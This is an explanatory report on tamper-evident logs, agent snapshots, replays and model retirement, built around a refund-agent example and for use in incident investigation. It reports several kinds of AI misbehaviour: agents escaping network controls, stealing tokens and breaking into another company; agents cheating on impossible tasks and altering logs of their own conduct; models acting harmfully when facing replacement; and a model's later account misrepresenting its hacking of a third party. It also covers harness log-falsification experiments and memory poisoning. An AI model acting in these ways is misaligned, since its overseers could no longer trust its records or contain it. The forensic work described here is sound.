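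A trusted timestamp is a statement, signed by an outside authority, that a particular hash existed at a particular time. It gives the log a date that doesn't depend on the shop's clock. If the shop got the root for day 120 stamped that night, nobody could plausibly accuse it of inventing the log after the complaint. The stamp proves only that somebody had written the entry by the time of the stamp, not that the payment happened at 14:02.

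A timestamp authority also stamps whatever it receives. A dishonest shop could get two versions of the day's log stamped, one with a manager's approval and one without, and present whichever suits it on day 320. This is called a fork, and each version is valid on its own. Bindschaedler and colleagues created forks at ten positions, and neither the hash chain nor the Merkle tree exposed any of them. They detected all ten by comparing the second version with roots they had already published under consecutive numbers. In their system, the earliest root published under a number counts, and a conflicting one is evidence of misconduct.

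Write-once storage prevents anyone from overwriting or deleting a file before a set date. If somebody deletes the day-120 entry from ordinary storage, hashes can prove that the entry is missing but can't restore it. Write-once storage would still hold the entry, provided that nobody at the shop can switch the protection off.

Few organisations need all of this. Bindschaedler and colleagues think a hash chain with write-once storage is enough for internal audits. They say that if two companies have already agreed on an auditor, a timestamp authority or a shared public log of hashes may be cheaper and simpler than their own method of publishing the roots on a blockchain. They think the blockchain is justified when the parties haven't agreed on anyone neutral. For disputes over refunds of up to 200 euros, a nightly timestamp is probably enough.

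### Three designs and what they cost

In *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) built a hash-chained log of a model's history. Small pieces of software inside the training and serving systems write an entry when, for example, somebody registers a dataset, finishes an evaluation or deploys a new version. Managers use a separate tool to add approvals, exceptions and formal statements to the same chain. A verification program recomputes the chain and reports the position of the first mismatch.

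In the shop, such a log could show who approved the instructions the agent was using on day 120. It wouldn't contain the payment, because its event types don't cover tool calls, delegations or retries, as Nian and colleagues point out. Ojewale and colleagues describe the overhead as modest but report no timings. They also say that an auditor can confirm from the chain that nobody has shortened the log, which overstates what a chain without an outside anchor can prove. Their architecture allows for outside timestamps, but the prototype stores only a chained file.

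The Agent Flight Recorder does cover individual actions, and for each one it stores nearly the same fields as the day-120 record in the previous section. It chains the entries, groups every 100 of them into a Merkle tree, and publishes a root for each group on a blockchain. The chain covers only a short record with a hash of the full content. The operator can encrypt the content and store it elsewhere, then give an auditor who is investigating three events the keys to only those three.

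The design deliberately leaves out the model's reasoning. The shop could still protect its separately stored reasoning traces by putting a hash of each trace in the main record.

With all protections on, the recorder took a median of 47.6 microseconds per event, against 20.3 for ordinary unprotected logging, and storage rose from 272 to 512 bytes per event. Publishing the roots for 100,000 events would cost about $2.30 on a low-cost network built on Ethereum, or $6,885 on Ethereum itself. For the refund agent's four million calls, the cost would be about $92 on the low-cost network or $275,000 on Ethereum. At 20,000 calls spread over a day, the agent fills a group of 100 in about seven minutes, so only about seven minutes of log would be exposed at any time.

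These figures come mostly from simulated workloads, plus five real runs of a coding agent that produced 38 events in total. The costs combine fees measured on a test network with assumed prices. Bindschaedler and colleagues report that their complete system detected every edit, deletion and reordering, but the simulated culprit didn't recompute the later hashes. If it had, only the published roots, not the chain itself, could have revealed the changes.

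Aegis, the tool gateway from the previous section, signs each record with a key specific to the agent and links the records in a hash chain. *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) reports a median overhead of 8.3 milliseconds for the whole detour through the gateway, including the security checks that block bad calls. This is more than 170 times as long as the 47.6 microseconds given earlier, but because it includes those checks, it gives little indication of how long the hashing takes.

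Where the log is stored affects write time more than the hashing does. In *Persona-Execution Separation* (2026), a hash-chained write took 39 to 56 microseconds in memory but a median of 6.34 milliseconds in a real product that wrote to a database, although that median rests on only 20 measurements. *Proof of Execution* (2026) reports about 2.7 milliseconds per execution for a prototype, including 0.8 milliseconds to seal the record. These times are short enough that speed is a poor reason to skip tamper evidence.

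### What hashing leaves open

The word "trustworthy", often used for hash-chained logs, covers four properties that can fail separately. The examples below show how each could fail for the day-120 payment.

| Property | How the record could lack it | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | Somebody changes 180 euros to 80 after the complaint | Hash chain or Merkle tree, anchored outside |
| Complete | The agent paid twice and the log has one payment | Numbered events; comparison with the payment provider |
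| Truthful when written | The harness recorded a manager's approval that never happened | A record from somebody else |
| Attributable | Three employees share the key that signs approvals | A separate key for each person and agent |

Hashing secures only the first property, and against the operator it does so only with an outside anchor.

Numbering the events helps reviewers check whether the record is complete. When entry 14 follows entry 12 in a chain that nobody has altered, a reviewer knows to ask about 13. But an event gets a number only when it reaches the recorder, so if the harness makes a payment through a route that skips the log, the numbering shows no gap. Bindschaedler and colleagues say explicitly that they don't try to guarantee completeness. They suggest that special hardware could one day prove to outsiders that the gateway was running the published code, which would make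 the gateway harder to bypass.

Hashing a record does not make it true. If the harness logs that a manager approved a payment when no manager did, the hash chain preserves the false entry, and an outsider may even trust it more because of the cryptography.

A signature proves that somebody with the key signed, so how well it identifies the signer depends on who could use the key. Bindschaedler and colleagues recommend that an approval carry a signature tying the approver to the specific action, because anyone can type a name into a text field.

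### Who can check what the harness wrote

In most agent systems, the harness carries out the agent's actions and also writes the only record of them. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, searched the source code of sixteen agent frameworks for a record that an outsider could verify without trusting the software that wrote it, and found none. Thirteen had nothing of the kind. The other three kept an append-only log, but the framework wrote that log itself. A language model made these judgements, and a model from another vendor agreed on fifteen frameworks and gave partial credit to the remaining one.

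The researchers then modified the harness of aider, a coding tool, to keep a hash chain over its own record and to falsify the record as it wrote it. In 14 runs the harness left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence that the model never produced. The chain verified in all 28 runs. This follows from how a hash chain works, but it is a useful demonstration that a valid chain does not guarantee an accurate log.

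Records can also be wrong without sabotage. When a model sends several tool calls in one reply, SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness, rejects the reply and prompts the model for a single call. It saves neither the reply nor the rejection. In one set of 28 runs, 19 records were missing tool calls for this or a similar reason, yet each looked complete. Across all 365 unaltered records, Dai and colleagues found 33 that would mislead a reader, nearly all of them from SWE-agent.

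A careful reader may not be a good substitute for a better log. Three AI models read records of coding runs and correctly named the fault in 74% to 91% of them, compared with at most 17% when they saw only the finished code. The models were much worse at judging whether a record was genuine. To test this, the researchers changed one item in each of 115 records, taking some care to make the changes inconspicuous, and asked readers whether anyone had altered the record.

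| Reader | Altered records it flagged | Genuine records it flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 85% | 42% |
| Majority of three human readers | 37% | 10% |

Gemini's 85% is less impressive given that it also wrongly flagged two in five genuine records. The models also overstated the share of their cited passages that rested on something other than the agent's own words, by 18 to 55 percentage points. An auditor who asks a model to read the refund log and confirm that it is genuine should expect a confident answer but little verification.

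Dai and colleagues made tampering detectable by keeping a second record that the harness didn't write. A harness has to communicate with the model and act on the computer, so they placed a separate logger at both points. It recorded the messages to and from the model, the programs that ran and the files that changed. A program then compared the two records. Anything only in the separate log had been omitted from the harness's record, and anything only in the harness's record had been invented or changed.

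This comparison exposed all 28 of the false records that had passed the hash check. In the strictest test, it detected 64 of 66 alterations. For that test, the researchers fixed every rule before the runs and used a model from a vendor whose models hadn't driven the earlier runs. The check for invented or changed text raised no false alarms on 84 genuine records, while the check for omissions flagged 15 of them because SWE-agent really had dropped calls.

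An earlier test on five record formats detected 109 of 115 alterations. It also wrongly flagged 37 of 115 genuine records under the exceptions that the researchers had named in advance, and one after they added more exceptions.

A harness can also give the model false information. In another experiment, the researchers had a harness change a failed software test into a pass before the model saw the result. The record and the messages to the model then contained the same false result, so comparing them would not have exposed the change. The logger on the computer had kept the test program's exit code, a number that shows whether it succeeded, and this exposed the change in all 11 runs in which a test had failed. Similarly, the refund agent's harness could send the model a message that a payment had failed when it had gone through. The model's transcript would match the harness's account, and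 only the payment provider's log would show the payment.

The evidence comes from coding tasks of at most seven minutes on five harnesses, so it is unclear how well the method would work on a refund desk or on runs that last for days. The method also makes demanding assumptions. The harness must have no way around the logger, and the company that runs the logger must be honest. A dishonest shop that runs both the harness and the logger can falsify both. Dai and colleagues partly addressed this by retrieving the model provider's stored copies of 708 calls, all of which matched their own log byte for byte. Because the shop can't rewrite the provider's copies, they are better evidence for the customer than another log on the shop's own servers.

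### Keeping the log out of the agent's reach

The harness might change a record, and agents also sometimes try to alter records of their own conduct. The transcripts from the July 2026 incident contained altered entries. An agent might do this without planning to deceive anyone, for example by deleting a log to clear space on a full disk or by following a stranger's hidden instructions. Yuan and colleagues open with the example of an attacker turning an agent against the audit log.

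The logger should run under a separate account from the agent, preferably on a separate machine. The agent's account may submit new entries but should not be able to change or delete old ones, or read the signing keys. To stop anything from bypassing the logger, Dai and colleagues cut off every other network route in their strictest test. No other outside connection succeeded in any of the 84 runs.

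The shop also has to decide whether the agent should keep paying refunds when the logger fails, leaving them unrecorded, or stop and make customers wait. Stopping makes sense for payments, since a late refund is easier to explain than a missing record. *Mandato* (2026) proposes a test for this kind of failure, in which engineers would deliberately interrupt the system and count how many of the calls that reached outside tools also appear in the log. The target is 100%, but the test is still only planned and has no results.

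For the refund desk, the easiest useful second source is the payment provider's log. Somebody other than the head of customer service, who owns the agent, should compare it with the shop's log every night. If the shop's log has 612 refunds for the day and the payment provider's has 613, the shop can look for the missing one while the transcripts are recent. The model provider's copies are also worth checking, at least for a sample of runs, before the model provider deletes them.

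## Preserving what the agent had learned

The payment provider's log can confirm the payment on day 120, but only a replay can test whether and how entry 17 affected the payment, and a replay needs a snapshot of the agent.

### What belongs in a snapshot

*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites measurements in which some coding harnesses used up to 40 times as many tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) per solved task as others running the same model. In other tests it cites, the ranking of the models changed with the harness. The snapshot therefore has to cover the harness and its settings as well as the model.

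| Component | How it changes | How the shop could lose it |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights, or the exact version of a rented model | The developer releases a new version | The provider withdraws the model, or the shop noted only a general name that now points to a newer version |
| Adapters | Somebody trains them again on new data | The new file overwrites the old one |
| System prompt (the standing instructions) | Staff edit the text | Nobody saves the old text |
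| Memory store | The agent adds entries and the harness merges them | The merge discards the originals |
| Saved skills | The agent revises its own procedures | A skill depends on a script that nobody copied |
| Tool definitions | Programmers change a tool's description or limits | The old description disappears in a software update |
| Sampling settings | Staff or the provider change a value such as the temperature | Nobody wrote down a default, and the provider changes it |
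| Environment image (operating system, harness code, libraries and files) | Software updates | An old package vanishes from its download site |

Tool definitions are part of the model's input, so they work as instructions, though they are easy to overlook because they look like technical configuration. If the payment tool's description was "for refunds" on day 120 and "for refunds with evidence" on day 320, replaying day 120 with the newer text could make the agent look more careful than it was.

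A snapshot should not contain live passwords or keys. A working payment key in an environment image would be the same kind of hazard as the signing-key material that agents left in a readable cache in July 2026. The shop can replace each key with a note of what the key permitted.

### A manifest for the refund agent

A manifest lists the components of a snapshot with their versions and hashes. This invented example describes the refund agent on the night before the disputed payment.

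| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Snapshot | No. 119, day 119, 23:59, no run in progress |
| Position in the log | After run 119,000 and tool call 2,380,000 |
| Model | Provider's dated version name; the shop has no copy of the weights |
| Adapters | None |
| System prompt | Instruction text no. 6, hash 41d0 |
| Memory store | Revision 212, 38 entries, hash 9be3 |
| Saved skills | Two, hashes 07fa and c52e |
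| Tool definitions | Set no. 9, hash e618 |
| Sampling settings | Temperature 0.7, no fixed random seed |
| Environment image | Image no. 31, with harness; payment key removed |

The model row shows a gap in the record, and a reviewer is better off knowing about it. The rest takes little storage. If the memory file is 50 kilobytes, 200 nightly copies take up 10 megabytes, and most of the other components don't change from one night to the next. The shop can add the manifest's hash to the midnight email to its accountant, so that nobody can later swap in a more flattering snapshot unnoticed.

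Now suppose the shop had kept only the memory file from day 200, and the harness had merged some entries on day 160 to save space. Entry 17 would be gone. The only entry about photos would be entry 31, which allows loyal customers quick refunds without a photo. Because that entry is dated day 160, 40 days after the payment, a reviewer could reasonably conclude that the agent's memory had nothing to do with the payment.

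A history of the memory file avoids this mistake, because it keeps every revision along with its cause.

| Revision | Day | Change | Written by | Prompted by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | 40 | Entry 17 created: no photo needed from repeat customers | Refund agent, run 39,518 | A customer's remark that the shop had never asked her for photos |
| 268 | 160 | Entries 17 and 23 merged into entry 31 | Harness, nightly merge | File over its size limit |

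The reviewer can now open the transcript of run 39,518 and see that the agent turned one customer's remark into a rule for everybody without asking a manager. But this is possible only while the transcript exists. Shah and Kathrotia say that the parts of a transcript that feed into a memory have to last as long as the memory. If the shop deleted transcripts after 90 days, it would have deleted the transcript of run 39,518 on day 130, while entry 17 was still in use.

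Some evidence from programming suggests that final copies are a poor guide to how a mistake happened. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study of AI-written security fixes that passed their tests but left the software vulnerable. The mistake rarely began at the step that changed the code, and judges disagreed most about its origin when they had only the final file.

Some products already keep such a history. According to *ChronoMem* (2026), Vertex AI Agent Engine, Google's service for running agents, records edits to each memory and can restore an earlier revision. The paper's own research system restores the whole memory to an earlier state, which the user can describe in ordinary language. The history of entry 17 is enough to trace that entry, but a replay requires the whole memory as it stood on day 120, because the other 37 entries were also in force.

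### Copying everything at the same moment

Even a complete snapshot can misrepresent an agent if its components were copied at different times. Suppose the shop's backup copies the memory file at 02:00 and the system prompt at 02:10. At 02:05, a manager replaces the prompt with one that requires a photo for every claim, and deletes entry 17 from the memory file because it contradicts the new rule. The backup then combines the new prompt with the old memory, which still includes entry 17. If the agent asks for a photo when the shop replays this backup, the shop may conclude that entry 17 was harmless, although no customer ever dealt with that combination.

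For a refund desk, the simplest fix is to stop taking new requests for a few minutes at night, let the current runs finish, and copy everything before restarting. If the desk can't pause, each store can keep numbered versions, and the manifest can list the versions that were current at one position in the log. The harness should also write the manifest's number into each run's record. Otherwise, a reviewer has to work out from timestamps which snapshot applied at, say, 14:02.

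Agents that run for days are harder to copy because they may never pause. Shah and Kathrotia mention systems that save the agent's context and working environment together, and report that most steps change nothing needed for recovery. A harness could therefore copy the environment only after steps that alter files or running programs.

Their own proposal is to record what happens whenever information moves between the places where an agent keeps it. They distinguish four such stores:

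- The working context is what the model has in front of it, together with the cache of intermediate results that the model's server keeps so that it doesn't have to process the same text again.
- The session history is the full transcript of one run.
- Persistent memory carries over from one run to the next.
- The environment is whatever the agent acts on, such as files or the shop's order system.

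Information moves between the stores or to another agent in eight ways. The agent observes its environment and acts on it. The harness assembles the context, compacts old parts of it into a summary, writes and consolidates memories, and rolls the agent back to an earlier state after an error. In systems with several agents, one can delegate a task to another.

A transfer can fail by admitting unchecked content, losing something in a rewrite, or restoring an earlier state incompletely. The customer's remark that became entry 17 was unchecked content. Shah and Kathrotia cite a more hostile example, in which a web agent read one manipulated product page, saved its hidden instructions to memory, and later recalled them on other websites.

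Rewriting an agent's records can drop the restrictions they contain. In one set of tests, programs that summarised an agent's context kept on average only 17% of the constraints the user had set. In another study, consolidating memories preserved the claim but lost the limits on its use in 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model, so a remark from an unreliable source could end up looking like an instruction. The resulting unauthorised actions stopped when each memory was stored with a label showing how much authority its source had. In the shop, such a label would have marked entry 17 as a customer's claim, and the merge on day 160 would have had to keep the label.

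Incomplete restoration is the most relevant failure for snapshots. After a rollback, the server's cache can still hold the results of steps that the harness has removed from the transcript. In an experiment on seven families of open-weight models, this leftover cache changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases, even though the discarded text was no longer in the request. Rebuilding the cache fixed every case. A complete, genuine transcript can therefore omit something that influenced the model. Shah and Kathrotia expect the problem mainly where a server keeps a session open across the rollback. They suggest that the harness record which cache belonged to which snapshot. If the provider hides the cache, the harness should note that and resend the full text after a rollback.

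Something similar may have happened in the July incident. Wijk and colleagues mention an agent that found its own messages on the shared board and reasoned that it didn't remember sending them. The container resets that left gaps in the transcripts are a likely explanation.

Shah and Kathrotia tested their design on 240 simulated multi-step runs. Half were normal, and in the other half they planted six kinds of fault, with 20 runs for each. The faults included a lost constraint, a stale server cache and an approval that the agent reused after a rollback. They compared their records with a log of tool calls and with OpenTelemetry, a common standard for tracing what software does.

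| Record | Faulty runs detected | Normal runs wrongly flagged | Faulty step correctly identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenTelemetry trace | 23.3% | 35.0% | 10.8% |
| Tool calls only | 16.7% | 0% | 16.7% |
| Transfer records, simple checks | 91.7% | 0% | 91.7% |
| Transfer records, with checks by a model | 98.3% | 0% | 98.3% |

These results are less impressive than they look, because the same researchers chose the faults and designed the records to reveal them. None of the runs came from a live deployment. The tests that removed fields from the records are more useful. Removing the links that show where each piece of text came from cut the share of correctly identified steps from 98.3% to 48.3%. The share was 65.0% without approvals and cache identifiers, and 83.3% without the before-and-after comparisons of rewritten text, so an organization that can't record everything should start with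 the links.

Keeping these records takes too little time and storage to be an obstacle. Without the checks by a model, seven of the eight kinds of record had median times of 12.5 to 22.1 microseconds, and the eighth, compaction, had a median of 81.6 microseconds. The average record was 524 bytes.

### Replaying the disputed refund

With snapshot 119 and the logged input from day 120, the shop can test what entry 17 did:

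1. Load the snapshot into an isolated environment with no connection to the real payment provider.
2. Give the model the exact input that the harness logged just before the payment.
3. Note whether the model pays, asks for a photo or refers the case to a person.
4. Repeat this many times, then do the same number of runs with entry 17 removed and nothing else changed.

This tests a single decision. To replay the whole run from the customer's first message, the shop also has to answer each tool call. It can reuse the recorded results as long as the agent makes the same calls as before. If the agent looks up a different order, there is no recorded result, and the shop needs a simulated order system. Even if each of the 20 calls has a 98% chance of matching the original, the whole run has only a 67% chance of matching.

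A replay can differ from the original run because a model's output is partly random. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software draws one. A fixed random seed makes the draws repeatable, but the refund agent ran without one, and not every provider offers that option.

Setting the temperature to zero, so that the software always takes the most probable token, doesn't guarantee identical output either. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions can change the result. With four significant digits, 1000 + 0.4 rounds to 1000, and adding another 0.4 still gives 1000. But adding 0.4 and 0.4 first gives 0.8, and 1000 + 0.8 rounds to 1001. A model's server processes requests from many customers in batches, and the batch size can change the order of the additions. The differences are tiny, but they can change which of two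 almost equally probable tokens the software takes, and everything the model writes afterwards builds on that token.

The outside world also changes. By day 320, order 7731 is recorded as refunded, so an agent that looked it up then would get a different answer from the one the agent got on day 120. The July agents would be much harder to replay because OpenAI has since removed Artifactory, the package service they exploited, from that research environment, and Hugging Face has replaced stolen credentials. Each agent also acted on messages from hundreds of others. To replay one of them, investigators would have to rebuild the vulnerable software in isolation and restore the message board as it stood when the agent acted.

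### How many replays are enough

Because of the randomness, a single replay proves little. If the agent shows a behaviour with probability p in each run, the chance of missing it in n independent runs is (1 − p)^n. For a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, the chance of missing it must be 5% or less, so n must be at least ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p).

For a behaviour that occurs in 5% of runs, the formula gives 58.4, so the shop needs 59 replays. It needs 299 for a behaviour that occurs in 1% of runs and 2,995 for one that occurs in 0.1%. Dividing three by the probability gives roughly the same numbers.

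If the shop runs 299 replays and never sees the behaviour, it can be fairly confident that the rate is below 1%, but not that it is zero. At 1,000 requests a day, a behaviour with a rate of 0.1% would occur about once a day, and 299 replays would miss it 74% of the time.

Running 299 replays takes little compute for a single refund decision, but it would take a lot for the July agents. Wijk and colleagues report that most of their transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens. At five million tokens per run, 299 full replays would take about 1.5 billion tokens.

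Suppose the shop runs 300 replays with entry 17 in the agent's memory and 300 without it. The agent pays the refund without a photo in 270 of the first group and 15 of the second. This is strong evidence that the agent usually waives the photo when the entry is in memory and rarely does otherwise. The shop therefore has good reason to check every other refund for which the model read entry 17.

The replays still can't prove that the entry caused the payment on day 120. The agent also paid 15 times without the entry, so it may have paid anyway in the original run. On these figures that is unlikely, at roughly one in 18, but nobody can repeat the random draw from day 120. If the rates had been 40% and 30%, the replays would show that the entry had some effect in general, but not whether it caused this payment. The estimate also assumes that the replay matches the original in every way that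 affects the decision, and a model may behave differently if it detects signs of a test.

Replays also help rule out explanations. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* reviews ten cases in which a model's worrying behaviour had a benign explanation. The refund agent may have paid because of entry 17, because its instructions told it to be generous, or because the customer sounded upset. The shop can find out which of these affect the decision by changing one at a time in replays, whereas a reviewer with only a transcript would have to guess.

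### When the shop only rents the model

The manifest does not include the model's weights, which becomes a problem when the provider withdraws the model. Anthropic announces withdrawals on its *Model deprecations* page, which gives an idea of how much warning customers get. On 30 September 2026, it notified developers that it would retire Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November, giving them 61 days' notice. Developers got between 60 and 114 days' notice for four earlier models on the page.

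If the refund agent's provider gave 61 days' notice on day 200, the model would become unavailable on day 261, 59 days before the complaint arrives.

The shop can't know on day 200 which payment a customer will dispute, but it can use the notice period to run tests that would be impossible later. With 38 memory entries, it could take a typical request for each one and compare 299 decisions with the entry to 299 without it. That makes 22,724 decisions, about as many as the number of tool calls the desk makes in a day. If the shop keeps the results, it will have evidence about entry 17 on day 320 even though the model is gone. (When in the retirement process to take the final snapshot is a separate matter.)

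The shop has to take some precautions earlier. It should request a specific dated version of the model rather than a general name that the provider can redirect to a newer one. It could also ask the provider to agree by contract to rerun logged inputs on a withdrawn model if a dispute arises. A small shop probably won't get such a contract, but a bank might.

If no such agreement exists, the shop could run the old inputs on the provider's next model. That would show what the new model does with entry 17 in its memory, which matters if the next refund agent inherits the file. It would be weak evidence about day 120, because the two models may respond differently to the same text.

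An open-weight model avoids the problem, because the shop can keep its own copy. If disputes about a task may surface years later, this is a serious reason to choose an open-weight model even if it is somewhat weaker.

### What developers have promised to keep

Whether anyone can ever rerun a withdrawn commercial model depends on its developer. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, from November 2025, promises to keep the weights of every publicly released model, and of every model in significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. The blogger thezvi wrote at the time, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, that these steps went beyond anything he had seen at other AI laboratories.

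Anthropic gives four reasons why retiring models has downsides. Users lose models they value, and researchers can no longer study them. Some Claude models took harmful actions in tests when they faced replacement and had no other recourse. Most speculatively, a model might have interests of its own. Anthropic doesn't list investigating past conduct as a reason, and its commitments are of limited use for that purpose. They cover weights but not the serving software or settings needed for a faithful replay, and they don't give customers or courts the right to have an old model run again.

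This hardly matters for a 200-euro refund, but it could for a serious incident involving an unreleased model. OpenAI says only a few of its staff used the research model behind the July break-in. It isn't clear that a promise worded like Anthropic's would cover such a model.

Anthropic had an incident of this kind in January 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*. It involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, and Anthropic found it only after locating a set of test sessions in August that its first review had missed. Anyone who wants to replay the incident needs that early version rather than the released one, and must have kept it for seven months without knowing why it would be useful.

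Storing a model's weights costs far less than keeping the model ready for use. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes, which fits on one ordinary hard drive. At an assumed price of 20 dollars per terabyte per month, storage costs 480 dollars a year. Keeping the model ready is expensive because it occupies specialised computers even when nobody is using it. Anthropic says this cost grows roughly in line with the number of models it serves, which is why it retires them. For most replays, an investigator would need only a few days of access to a model loaded from storage.

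On 5 January 2026, Claude Opus 3 became the first model to go through Anthropic's full retirement process. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* reports that paying users of its chat service can still use the model and that developers can request access. This access goes beyond the original commitments, but Anthropic doesn't commit to providing it for every model. In its developer documentation, Anthropic says it hopes to make past models publicly available again at some point.

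### Interviewing a model before retirement

Anthropic also promised to interview each model before retirement and to keep the transcript and a report on the model's deployment with its weights. It will document any preferences the model has about future models but doesn't promise to act on them. In a trial, Claude Sonnet 3.6 was mostly neutral about its retirement and asked for a standard interview procedure and more support for users attached to a particular model. Anthropic then introduced both. Opus 3 asked for a place to share its reflections, so Anthropic gave it a newsletter.

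These interviews are of little use for finding out what an agent did, though they may be worthwhile for the models' sake. A model's weights normally contain no memory of individual conversations with customers. Before Anthropic interviewed Opus 3 about its deployment, staff gave the model details of that deployment. If the shop asked its model why it paid 180 euros on day 120, the model would have to read the transcript and interpret it, as anyone else would. Anthropic acknowledges that context can bias a model's interview answers, as can how far the model trusts the company and believes the interview is genuine.

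The January incident shows how a model's later account can differ from its reasoning at the time. During a hacking exercise, Opus 4.6 broke into a computer belonging to an outside organisation. According to SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’*, in about 1% of its reasoning blocks the model considered that the target might be an unrelated third party. When Anthropic questioned it later, it described the computer as a purpose-built target 79% of the time and as a real machine that belonged to the exercise 21% of the time, but never said that the organisation was probably an unrelated third party.

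The possibility that would matter most to the victim was therefore in the trace but not in the interview. The split between the two answers is another reason for caution, since an investigator who asked only once would have had about a one in five chance of getting the less common account. Repeated questioning can still be useful as a kind of replay that shows how the model tends to interpret a situation, but it isn't testimony about what the model was thinking in January.

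### The locked research model

Preservation was hardest in the July incident, because the model that investigators most needed to study had just broken into another company. OpenAI reports that by 23 July it had shut down all workloads that used this family of models and locked their weights. Six days later it shut down another checkpoint from the same family that it had since found. OpenAI also removed available copies of the checkpoints from their original locations and began to replace the encryption keys. Replacing the keys was a sensible precaution, because on 19 July agents had obtained access tokens for the service that stored the company's secrets.

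In an update dated 28 July, OpenAI (2026) described the model as "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted" from research access. The next day, OpenAI agreed with METR and Redwood Research on the scope of their investigation.

The case for locking the model is strong. Anyone who stole the weights could have run them without OpenAI's controls, because the classifiers and monitoring are separate from the weights. Theft would also be hard to undo, since nobody can recall a copied file. To replay the incident properly, OpenAI would have had to give the model tools and an environment to attack, a few weeks after a similar environment had failed to contain it.

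But the lock left important questions unanswered. The people who built the ExploitGym test estimate that about 30–40% of its tasks are impossible, and many of the agents that looked for ways to cheat had received one of these. Wijk and colleagues had some 1,300 transcripts with full reasoning, but could not tell from them whether the model would also have looked for ways to cheat on a task it could solve, or whether it would have stopped if the instructions had mentioned that outside companies were off limits. The agreed scope did not cover whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

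GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also involved, was still available, and a replay with it could help somewhat. If Sol joined a simulated attack as readily as the research model had, the setting would be a more likely explanation than anything peculiar to the research model. Investigators would learn less from a refusal, because OpenAI had trained the research model specifically for persistence and for working with other agents.

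As a compromise between free access and none, investigators could give the model written questions and recorded situations on a computer without a network connection, and read the next step it proposes without carrying it out. The model would have no tools, so this would be far less dangerous than a full replay, but still enough for the single-decision test described above. An OpenAI employee could operate the machine, with every query logged and the weights kept in the building.

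If OpenAI encrypts the model instead of deleting it, a later investigation could still get access, as long as somebody keeps the keys. (Orders to destroy a model raise separate questions.) Losing the keys would amount to deletion, so at least two people should be able to recover them, but no one should be able to do it alone.

### What training checkpoints could add

Investigators can use the final weights to study how the research model behaves. To find out when it began to behave that way, they need earlier checkpoints, which developers save mainly so they can resume training after a failure.

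On 28 July, METR published a proposal for how outside researchers could investigate such incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to be able to run the models involved, reproduce the behaviour and search the training data for similar incidents. It also wants them to ask whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether it emerged suddenly. How the behaviour arose in training was also outside the scope of the investigation at OpenAI.

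According to OpenAI's chronology, an agent with an impossible spreadsheet task tried and failed to get internet access through Artifactory during a training run on 8 May. On 12 May an agent left a note there asking others for a missing file, and the next day other agents began to find such notes. By 26 May agents had reached the internet. OpenAI says it trained the agents that set up the July message board while these routes were open. Training may have rewarded agents that used the routes, because those agents completed more tasks.

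With checkpoints, investigators could test this by giving each one the same impossible task in a simulated environment and counting how often it looks for other agents' notes or tries to get around the network controls. If the rate is close to zero in the checkpoint from early May and high in the one from June, something changed the agent's behaviour between those dates. Investigators could then search the training data from those weeks for runs in which such behaviour earned a reward.

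They wouldn't have to test every checkpoint. With 64 intervals between saved checkpoints, they could test the middle checkpoint, discard the half in which the rate didn't change, and repeat. Six tests would narrow the change down to one interval. This works only if the rate rises once and stays high. If it rises gradually or goes up and down, they need more tests, and there may be no single moment when it changed.

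Even a sharp jump would show when the behaviour appeared but not what caused it, because a developer often changes several things at once. To identify the cause, investigators would have to repeat the training from the checkpoint before the jump, leaving out the suspected data. The Decoder's account lists such experiments, called ablations, as an option for especially thorough investigations. They take much more computation than replays, but less than training the model from scratch.

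At 2 terabytes each, 64 checkpoints take up 128 terabytes, which costs about 31,000 dollars a year to store at the price assumed above. Checkpoints that allow training to resume are several times larger, because they also contain the training program's internal state. A developer that doesn't want to keep them all could normally keep widely spaced ones, and save every checkpoint around an unexplained event. Under that rule, the note from 12 May would have been a reason to stop deleting checkpoints.

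## Retiring the agent and dealing with what it left in other systems

On day 200 the refund shop replaces its agent with a newer one. Whoever closes the old agent's accounts has to make sure it can't make any more payments, and save anything that might later explain the ones it made. If they do these steps in the wrong order, the shop can lose the agent's memory file while its payment key still works.

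### A planned retirement on day 200

Nothing is urgent on day 200, so the shop can save first and shut down afterwards.

1. Record the decision and its owner. The head of customer service writes down why the agent is stopping, what replaces it, and who carries out each step below. She also lists what depends on the agent, such as a weekly finance report that reads its log.
2. Stop new work. New requests go to the successor, and the runs in progress finish. If somebody cut off the order system in the middle of a run, the agent might pay a refund without marking the order, and the next agent could pay it again.
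3. Place any legal hold, which is an instruction to suspend deletion of records that a court or an investigator may need. Nobody has complained about the day-120 payment yet, so the hold covers only the disputes that the shop knows about. The shop should ask its suppliers to stop deleting too. If the model provider deletes transcripts after 30 days, each day of delay loses the provider's copies of another thousand runs.
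4. Take the final snapshot, load it somewhere isolated, and repeat a few logged decisions. If the copy doesn't work, the original is still there. The last hash of the log goes to the accountant that night.
5. Revoke the credentials for payments, orders, the help desk, email and the model. Then try each one and confirm that the service refuses it.
6. Make an inventory of the artifacts.
7. Preserve each artifact that might matter, then remove it or give it a new owner.
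8. Check that nothing still acts.
9. Close the registry entry by marking the agent as retired. The entry stays in place, with the location of the snapshot and the logs, because whoever handles the complaint on day 320 will start there.

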